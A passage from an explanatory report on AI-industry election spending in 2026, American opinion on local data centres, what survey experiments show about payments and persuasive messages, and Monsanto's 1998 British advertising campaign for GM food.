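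Public First called November's results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". It did better than its rival, but most of the Republicans either network supported lost, including Public First's candidate in Alabama. Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### Why the candidates lost

One explanation is that voters rejected AI money. On the same day, they rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures, according to Stan. Andrews's nickname for Graham shows that a Democrat thought the subject would hurt a Republican in a conservative state. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) credited anger about data centres with helping Democrats win several important races.

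But the ballot measures were about data centres, and a voter can oppose one without knowing or caring who paid for a senator's commercials. AI was also a minor issue for most voters. A survey of more than 6,000 people by Blue Rose Research, a polling firm that works for Democrats, ranked it 29th of 39 issues in importance, although it had risen faster than any other.

A national swing to the Democrats explains the table better. Every losing bet in it was on a Republican. AI groups picked the winner in three races. In North Carolina and Colorado they had opposed a Republican or supported a Democrat, and in Nebraska they had supported a Republican senator whose opponent was an independent. Party is enough to predict almost the whole table. Yglesias, who raises money for Democrats, wrote in *Slow Boring candidates won the midterms* (2026) that the country voted a little over four points more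 Democratic than public information had suggested. A Republican whom a group had backed in a seat that looked safe could therefore end up in a close race. In western Montana, one of the "reliably Republican" districts that Leading the Future chose in April, the result was still unknown the morning after the election.

The two explanations overlap, because anger about data centres may have been part of the swing. Comparing Graham's result with those of the other Republicans on the South Carolina ballot would help to separate the explanations. If she did much worse than the others, something about her or her backers lost her votes.

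The primaries are a useful check because a swing between the parties cannot decide a contest among Democrats. In March, AI and cryptocurrency groups spent millions in the Democratic primaries in Illinois and "lost often", according to Fortune (2026). White wrote at the time that it was unclear whether voters were reacting against the money or the groups had simply opposed strong candidates. She thinks the November results show that it was a backlash. But the swing could have caused the November defeats, so they are weak evidence of a backlash in Illinois.

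The hardest explanation to test is that the losing candidates were weak. Graham had needed a runoff to win her party's nomination, which suggests that many Republicans had doubts about her. Groups also spend more on struggling candidates, so a list of expensive races will contain many losers even if the money helped a little. In New York, both Bores and Lasher were strong candidates, and the winner had the support of the former mayor and the outgoing congressman.

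### Overriding state laws

The election results matter to the companies mainly because of the next fight over state laws. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) described blocking state AI rules as the purpose of the pro-industry spending. Trump has proposed a national framework that would bar states from enforcing their own AI rules, but Congress had done little about it by the summer. Rogelberg wrote that a slow Congress suits Leading the Future, and that a patchwork of state laws suits Anthropic and Public First.

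Some of the pressure targets state politicians directly. The White House pushed Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, to drop a bill on AI transparency. He campaigned against AI super PACs and won his race for the state Senate in June, saying his priorities would not change. Leading the Future has also funded a committee supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, where the fight over AI rules has been especially lively, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). A governor can veto a state AI bill without waiting for Congress to override state law.

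Anthropic's lobbying turned out to be more like its rivals' than its donation had implied. On 16 October, less than three weeks before the election, Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been showing to members of Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reported that safety advocates thought the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. Under Anthropic's bill, people who test AI models for danger would not have needed a licence. The government could have blocked a model's release only by convincing a court that a catastrophe was imminent, which is a demanding standard for an unprecedented risk.

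The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said that this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. The company had not strictly contradicted itself, because Public First Action objects to overriding state laws without adequate federal safeguards, and Anthropic could argue that its bill supplied them. The advocates complained that the safeguards were too weak to justify overriding state laws. Bores's supporters had described their side as the one that would regulate powerful companies, and some of them now had reason to ask which state laws Anthropic would override.

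## Experiments on whether messages and payments change minds

Nobody can rerun the South Carolina Senate race without the AI money to see how Graham would have done. Survey experiments get around this problem on a smaller scale by randomly giving some respondents a message or an offer, giving others a different one or none, and comparing their answers. Because the groups are random, they should be alike in other ways, so a large gap between their answers probably comes from the message or offer.

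These experiments record what people say, usually minutes after they read something and without hearing counterarguments. Saying yes to a data center has no consequences for a respondent, whereas a resident of Hazle Township who says yes may end up living beside one.

Effects also fade. In 2006 the political scientist Alan Gerber and three colleagues persuaded Rick Perry's campaign for governor of Texas to randomize when and where it broadcast its early commercials. Perry's support jumped where they ran, but most of the gain disappeared within about a week. The effects of political advertising tend to be small. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck (2020) tested commercials from the 2016 presidential campaign in 59 experiments with about 34,000 people. On average, a commercial moved a candidate's rating by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale.

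Messages about data centres could do better than that, because people have had less time to make up their minds. Kennedy (2026), in *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative*, reported that many were still unsure about data centres or unfamiliar with them in September. In CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* (2026), few people claimed to know a lot about the subject. If these opinions are easy to change, though, the other side can easily change them back.

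### What $10,000 would buy

The National Security Institute at the University of Virginia has been surveying Americans about data centres since June 2026. It considers the buildings vital to national security and describes public opinion as a resource that companies can run short of, like water or land. In its *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), 65% of the more than 3,200 adults surveyed opposed a data centre in their area.

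They asked the 2,642 people who did not support one to imagine that a technology company was negotiating with their local government over a one-time tax rebate for every resident. They then asked how large the rebate would have to be before respondents would be "willing to say" they supported the project. The median answer was $10,000, and 22% wanted more than $1 million.

The institute does not state whether that median counts people who refused any sum. Its chart leaves them out, along with everyone who asked for more than $1 million. Some help comes from an unsigned analysis notebook, *Data Center Public Sentiment*, which appears to contain an earlier batch of the same survey. Only 28 of its 2,523 respondents have no price recorded, so most people who meant "never" must have typed a number. One strong opponent entered minus $1. Another person entered a 1 followed by 308 zeros, and 141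 people asked for more than $1 billion. Refusals written this way would push the median up, if the researchers kept them in. But someone could also type zero to mean that no sum was enough, which would pull it down. Claude, which the analysts used to simulate 300 respondents, warned them about this. (It did less well at guessing how people felt about data centres.)

How much support $10,000 would buy on paper depends on which respondents the median covers. If it covers all 2,642, about 1,320 would accept that sum or less. Adding the 560 or so who already supported a local data centre brings support to about 59% of the sample. If the median leaves out the 22% who wanted more than $1 million, only about 1,030 would accept, and support would reach roughly 50%. If it also leaves out a further group of refusers, support would stay below half. Even the lower figures would be a large rise from 17%.

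The stated price may be too high or too low. The question described the company as willing to negotiate, which invites people to start high, but people may also agree more easily when both the building and the money are hypothetical. The offer was for each resident, which the institute calculated would cost $240 million in a median-sized county. A week after the study came out, NorthPoint announced $10,000 for each household in Hazle Township, which would give a couple half of what two median respondents had asked for.

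The median amount people wanted rose with household income, from $10,000 for those with incomes under $75,000 to $25,000 for those between $75,000 and $150,000, and $50,000 above that. A developer who used these figures as a guide would look for sites in poor places, and would soon be accused of bribery, as NorthPoint was in Pennsylvania's old coal country.

The UVA National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) describes a later experiment on what kinds of company investment people would prefer. The researchers randomly divided participants into four groups and asked their opinion at the start and end. The overview doesn't include the results. This design is sounder than the price question because some people change their answer when asked the same thing twice, and comparing the groups helps separate that drift from the effect of an offer.

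### When money puts people off

The UVA researchers asked only non-supporters what payment would win their support, so they could not tell whether payment would also drive supporters away, as it did in the best-known study of the subject.

In 1993 the Swiss authorities were considering the village of Wolfenschiessen as a site for nuclear waste. The economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee surveyed 305 residents, and *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997) reports that 50.8% said they would accept the site. The interviewers then repeated the question, adding that parliament would pay every resident between about $2,200 and $6,500 a year, depending on the version. Acceptance fell to 24.6%. It was no higher for larger payments than for smaller ones, and when the interviewers raised the offer for people who had refused, only one changed their mind.

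Frey and Oberholzer-Gee called this crowding out, meaning that an offer of money weakens people's willingness to accept something out of duty or goodwill. Many villagers seem to have agreed at first because the waste had to go somewhere and their village was a suitable place. Once they were offered money, they considered whether it was enough, and most decided it was not. A rival explanation is that the money made the site sound more dangerous, since people are not usually paid to accept something harmless. When the economists asked about this directly, only about 6% of respondents connected the size of the payment with the size of the risk. People may not always know why they changed their answer, so this does not fully rule out the rival explanation.

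In 1994, however, the developer offered annual payments to the municipality, and Wolfenschiessen's voters accepted the project. The canton of Nidwalden, which includes the village, voted it down the following year. The 1994 payments were negotiated and went to the community, whereas the survey had offered cheques to individuals. People who feel bought by a cheque may not feel bought by a lower tax bill, though one village is very little evidence.

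Payment can crowd out only support that already exists. Half of Wolfenschiessen's residents were willing to take the waste without payment, but only 17% of people in the UVA survey supported a local data centre. If payment drove away half of those supporters, as it did in Switzerland, the projected total would fall by about nine points, to between 41% and 50%, which is still far above 17%. Crowding out is therefore a smaller risk for a company making an offer in a hostile township than it was for the Swiss government, but the risk is greater in places that have so far been friendly.

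Studies of wind farms give more reason to think that money can change minds. Ben Hoen and colleagues (2019) surveyed about 1,700 Americans living within five miles of a large wind turbine and found that neighbours who received payments thought better of the turbines. Some of them were presumably paid because they had liked the idea enough to lease their land, so the payments explain only part of the difference. Charles Warren and Malcolm McFadyen (2010) found that residents of the Scottish island of Gigha, who own their turbines, were more positive about wind farms than residents of nearby Kintyre, where companies own them. Fabian Musall and Onno Kuik (2011) found a similar difference between two German towns.

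These communities had a share in the project, with some say in how the turbines were operated and income for as long as they ran. Data centre developers have rarely offered similar terms. The closest is Anthropic's suggestion of a pilot in which residents would receive a continuing return.

### The building or the industry?

People may also refuse money because their real objection is to the company offering it. To test this, the UVA institute compared data centres with three other unpopular facilities. Researchers asked each of 809 adults about one randomly chosen type of facility within ten miles of home: a data centre, a distribution warehouse, a nuclear power plant or a landfill (Cole 2026, *The Data Center Backlash is Not About Data Centers*). Respondents saw only one type so that they could not rank the facilities against each other.

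Warehouses were the most popular and landfills the least, and people preferred the nuclear plant to the data centre. Respondents also rated how much each facility would benefit themselves, their neighbourhood, their town, their state and the country. The data centre was the only facility whose expected benefits kept growing with distance from home. People rated it almost as beneficial to the country as the nuclear plant, but the least beneficial to their own town. They also thought its developer was the most likely to break promises and hurt the community to get ahead.

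The institute concludes that people judge a landfill on its own merits but judge a data centre by their views of the AI industry. The researcher Maura Austin, quoted in *UVA study says fears about data centers aren't really about data centers* (Kutner 2026), says, "We think people are channeling that resistance into data centers." In August, Daniel Castro, president of the technology think tank ITIF, had worried that Americans were opposing infrastructure their country needs (ITIF 2026). A global survey that ITIF cites found much less support for data centres in the United States than elsewhere. The buildings are much the same everywhere, so they probably don't explain the difference.

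But the four facilities differ in many ways besides their connection with AI. A third of the people asked about warehouses mentioned jobs without prompting, and all of those who did expected jobs to be a benefit. For data centres, 15% mentioned jobs, and a fifth of those, or about six of the roughly 200 people asked, were sceptical. Data centres employ few people once they are built, so respondents who expected little benefit for their town were fairly accurate. They may distrust developers because the deal is bad for the town, without having any strong view of AI.

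The Harvard political scientist Stephen Ansolabehere argues in the Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) that Americans judge data centres as they judge other big industrial projects. In his November 2025 poll, data centres had more supporters than opponents, and nearly two-thirds of respondents expected a data centre to create long-term jobs, but opinion had changed a good deal by the time of the UVA experiment. Yet the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that local opposition rose during 2026 without any worsening in views of AI, which weakens the idea that people are really judging the AI industry when they oppose data centres.

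A cleaner test would describe the same building to everyone and mention AI to only half of them. Several polls come close to this. In May 2026 Napolitan News Service (2026) told 1,000 registered voters that data centres power the internet used for remote work, telehealth and streaming, and 49% favoured one in their community while 40% opposed it. Two months earlier, Gallup had mentioned AI in its question and found 27% in favour. *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulating AI, is more informative. It found that 57% wanted to keep out a local data centre with no special rules for AI, and that opposition fell to 38% when safety rules were attached.

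AI safety rules don't reduce noise or electricity bills, so the 19-point fall suggests that part of the objection is to AI itself. The group claims "majority support" for the regulated version, but the figure is 47%. The wording may also matter, since few people would vote against "guardrails".

Each explanation probably holds for different people. The neighbours in Lowell Township who asked about water wanted an answer, and a good one might have satisfied some of them.

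### Messages that seem to work

Pollsters have tested many arguments for data centres, and nearly all appear to persuade people. The Rainey Center's *Data Centers* (2026) reports the most striking results, from an online poll of 1,010 registered voters in May. The think tank told them that modern data centres recycle water much as car washes do, and that many fill their cooling systems once and reuse the water for up to ten years. It then asked: "Does knowing this information change your view of data centers?" In response, 37% said it made them more supportive and 6% less supportive. The Rainey Center concluded that opposition rests on misinformation that "crumbles" when voters hear the facts.

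The question cannot support that conclusion, because it asks people to report their own change of mind. Matthew Graham and Alexander Coppock found in *Asking about Attitude Change* (2021) that many people who are asked how their opinion has changed instead report what their opinion is. For example, someone who has always liked data centres might hear a pleasant fact about them and say "more supportive". In the Rainey poll, 29% of voters already had a favourable view, so in principle they could account for most of the 37%. But people reporting their existing opinion cannot fully explain the answers, because 48% had an unfavourable view and hardly any of them said "less supportive".

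People whose views do change might also change them only slightly. A strong opponent who becomes a mild opponent counts as a convert, and so does a supporter who becomes more enthusiastic, but neither changes the number of people for or against. Respondents may also feel it would be slightly rude to say that something the questioner has just presented as fact made no difference to them.

The table shows that the size of the effect depends heavily on how pollsters measure it. In the first three tests, people judged one-sided statements or conditions. In the last two, pollsters compared random groups or asked the same question before and after.

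| What people heard | How the pollster measured change | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres reuse their cooling water | People said whether their view had changed | 37% more supportive, 6% less | Rainey Center |
| Developers will offset residents' costs | People said whether they would be more supportive | About 75% more supportive | Fernandez |
| A local data centre will come with AI safety rules | Answers with and without the rules | Opposition 38% instead of 57% | AI Policy Institute |
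| Comparisons that put water or power use in context | Random groups compared | Little change | Clark and Halsey |
| Questions and rebuttals about AI and jobs | Same question before and after | Concern about AI up from 57% to 59% | Rainey Center |

The second row comes from Fernandez (2026), *People against data centers are really opposed to a 'bad bargain'*. The last row is the Rainey Center's best evidence about persuasion, because the center asked about concern before and after a series of questions. In between, respondents heard that AI would create new jobs, that unemployment had stayed around 4%, and that 60% of today's jobs did not exist in 1940. They ended very slightly more worried than they began. Fears about jobs may be harder to shift than fears about water, but the method must explain some of the difference.

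The Rainey Center also compared eight arguments in favour of building, and all of them won by 24 to 37 points. The ranking might still be useful, because whatever inflates the answers should inflate all eight. Arguments about taxes and blue-collar jobs beat the claim that China will win the AI race, which Build American AI had paid influencers to repeat. When the pollster made voters choose, 48% put local worries about electricity and water ahead of building at home, and 28% put building first.

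The winning argument, however, starts with a complaint about "lies", followed by the claim that "the truth is" that new data centres bring their own power instead of drawing from the grid. Some do, but Meta's site in Louisiana will rely on power stations built by the local utility. Survey respondents don't hear that rebuttal, but a public meeting in Lowell or Hazle would have several hundred opponents who could make it. In experiments in 2007, the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman showed that when people hear strong arguments from both sides, the effects largely cancel out.

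Hart Research (2026) asked Virginians about ending the state's tax breaks for data centres, then read out three arguments for keeping them, including a warning that investment would stop. A majority still wanted to end them. This is a tougher test than the Rainey Center's, but the results were published by Clean Virginia, an energy policy campaign group on the opposite side of the argument.

Most poll sponsors find that voters want what the sponsor wants. Global Strategy Group's *Voters hesitant on data centers in their community generally* (2026), a survey for the environmental group Climate Power, found voters receptive to data centres that run on wind and solar power. The AI Policy Institute found them receptive to AI safety rules. Pollsters can get these results without cheating, because voters like most conditions that sound sensible and each sponsor chooses which condition to test.

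A message that works in a survey can shift national opinion only if enough people hear it. The Rainey Center found that only 9% of voters had heard about the signing of the Ratepayer Protection Pledge two months after the White House ceremony. In the poll, hearing about the pledge produced a net gain of 22 points. If that gain were entirely real but only 9% of the public heard the message, national opinion would move by about two points.

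Support also depends on who delivers the message. Respondents were told that the pledge was President Trump's, and 68% of his voters supported it, compared with 48% of Kamala Harris's. *What do people know about data centers?* (Plautz and Marshall, 2026) also reported that views of data centres swing when people associate the projects with Trump. A company that associates itself with a president may gain supporters in one party and lose them in the other.

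Commitments seem to persuade people more than facts do. Chalfant (2026) reports in *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds* that promises to cover electricity costs and limit local environmental damage weakened support for statewide moratoriums. But poll respondents can assume that a company will keep its word. Third Way, a centrist think tank, found that Americans do not trust technology companies or the government to protect their interests, and that they would support data centres only if their own communities gained a lot and did not bear the costs. Microsoft made such promises in writing in Lowell but has not yet won approval there.

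### Does knowing more about AI help?

The Rainey Center's confidence in education is based on the old idea that people fear a technology because they do not understand it. Research is mixed on whether knowledge of AI is correlated with approval of it.

In a 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe found that support for developing AI was higher among people with more education or programming experience. By contrast, *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel, 2025) found that people who knew less about AI were keener to use it. They were more likely to find it magical, and the awe made them want to try it, though they did not think it more capable or ethical than better-informed people did. If that is right, explaining how a chatbot works could put off some of a company's most enthusiastic customers.

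The two findings may not conflict. A programmer with a degree had reason in 2018 to expect a good living from AI, which could have raised her approval regardless of what she knew about neural networks. Also, Tully's team studied eagerness to use AI, which is different from approving of it. Neither study can show what would happen if a company taught people more about AI, because knowledgeable people differ from others in income, age and work. Gallup's trends in knowledge and opinion can't show this either.

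Experiments that randomly give people information are better evidence, and they suggest that facts change beliefs more easily than preferences. Zhang ran three for *No Rage Against the Machines* (2019), telling American workers about the threat of automation. The workers became more convinced that it endangered jobs, but their views on welfare, trade and immigration stayed the same. Similarly, a company could convince people that data centres use little water and still not persuade them to accept one.

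Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested headlines in experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some headlines warned of AI catastrophe, some described present harms such as bias, and others described AI's benefits. Reading about catastrophe made people worry more about it but did not make them worry less about present harms, which remained the larger concern. These results give limited support to AI executives who, like Altman, blame public hostility on warnings of doom, because complaints about jobs and misinformation do not depend on those warnings.

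### Monsanto's advertisements, 1998

Companies have used advertising before to try to change minds about a disputed technology, and in one case their private polling leaked. In 1996, soya beans that the American company Monsanto had genetically modified to survive its weedkiller began to arrive in Britain. Suppliers mixed them with ordinary soya, which is used in many processed foods, so shoppers could not easily avoid them. The new crop benefited farmers but gave shoppers no benefit they could notice.

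In June 1998 Monsanto began an advertising campaign in British newspapers that cost about £1 million. Unusually for corporate advertising, it invited readers to consider other views and gave contact details for critics such as Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth. The advertisements also made confident claims about safety and feeding the world.

Monsanto had hired Stanley Greenberg, President Clinton's former pollster, to track opinion. In November Greenpeace released a leaked copy of his report, which described an "ongoing collapse of public support" for genetically modified food in Britain. Each time he thought support had reached its lowest point, it fell further.

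The campaign may not have caused the fall. Britons were still angry about the government's handling of BSE, or "mad cow disease", which ministers had long insisted posed no danger to people. Prince Charles attacked genetically modified food in a newspaper that June, and in August a scientist, Arpad Pusztai, said on television that modified potatoes had harmed laboratory rats. Monsanto was advertising amid bad publicity, as Meta was with its film about snowboarding, and there was no comparison group of Britons who had not been exposed to the campaign. The polling does show that £1 million of advertising was not enough to stop the decline.

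The advertisements also did some damage. In 1999 Britain's Advertising Standards Authority upheld several complaints about their claims. That October Monsanto's chief executive, Robert Shapiro, told a Greenpeace conference that the company had probably "irritated and antagonized more people than we have persuaded".

Another genetically modified food had sold well in Britain without a campaign to defend the technology. From 1996 Sainsbury's and Safeway stocked a purée made from modified tomatoes, which was clearly labelled and cost less by weight than ordinary purée. Shoppers who disliked the idea could buy the ordinary kind, and many people chose the cheaper one. Sales fell once the wider row began, and the supermarkets withdrew the purée in 1999 as they removed modified ingredients from their own-brand food.
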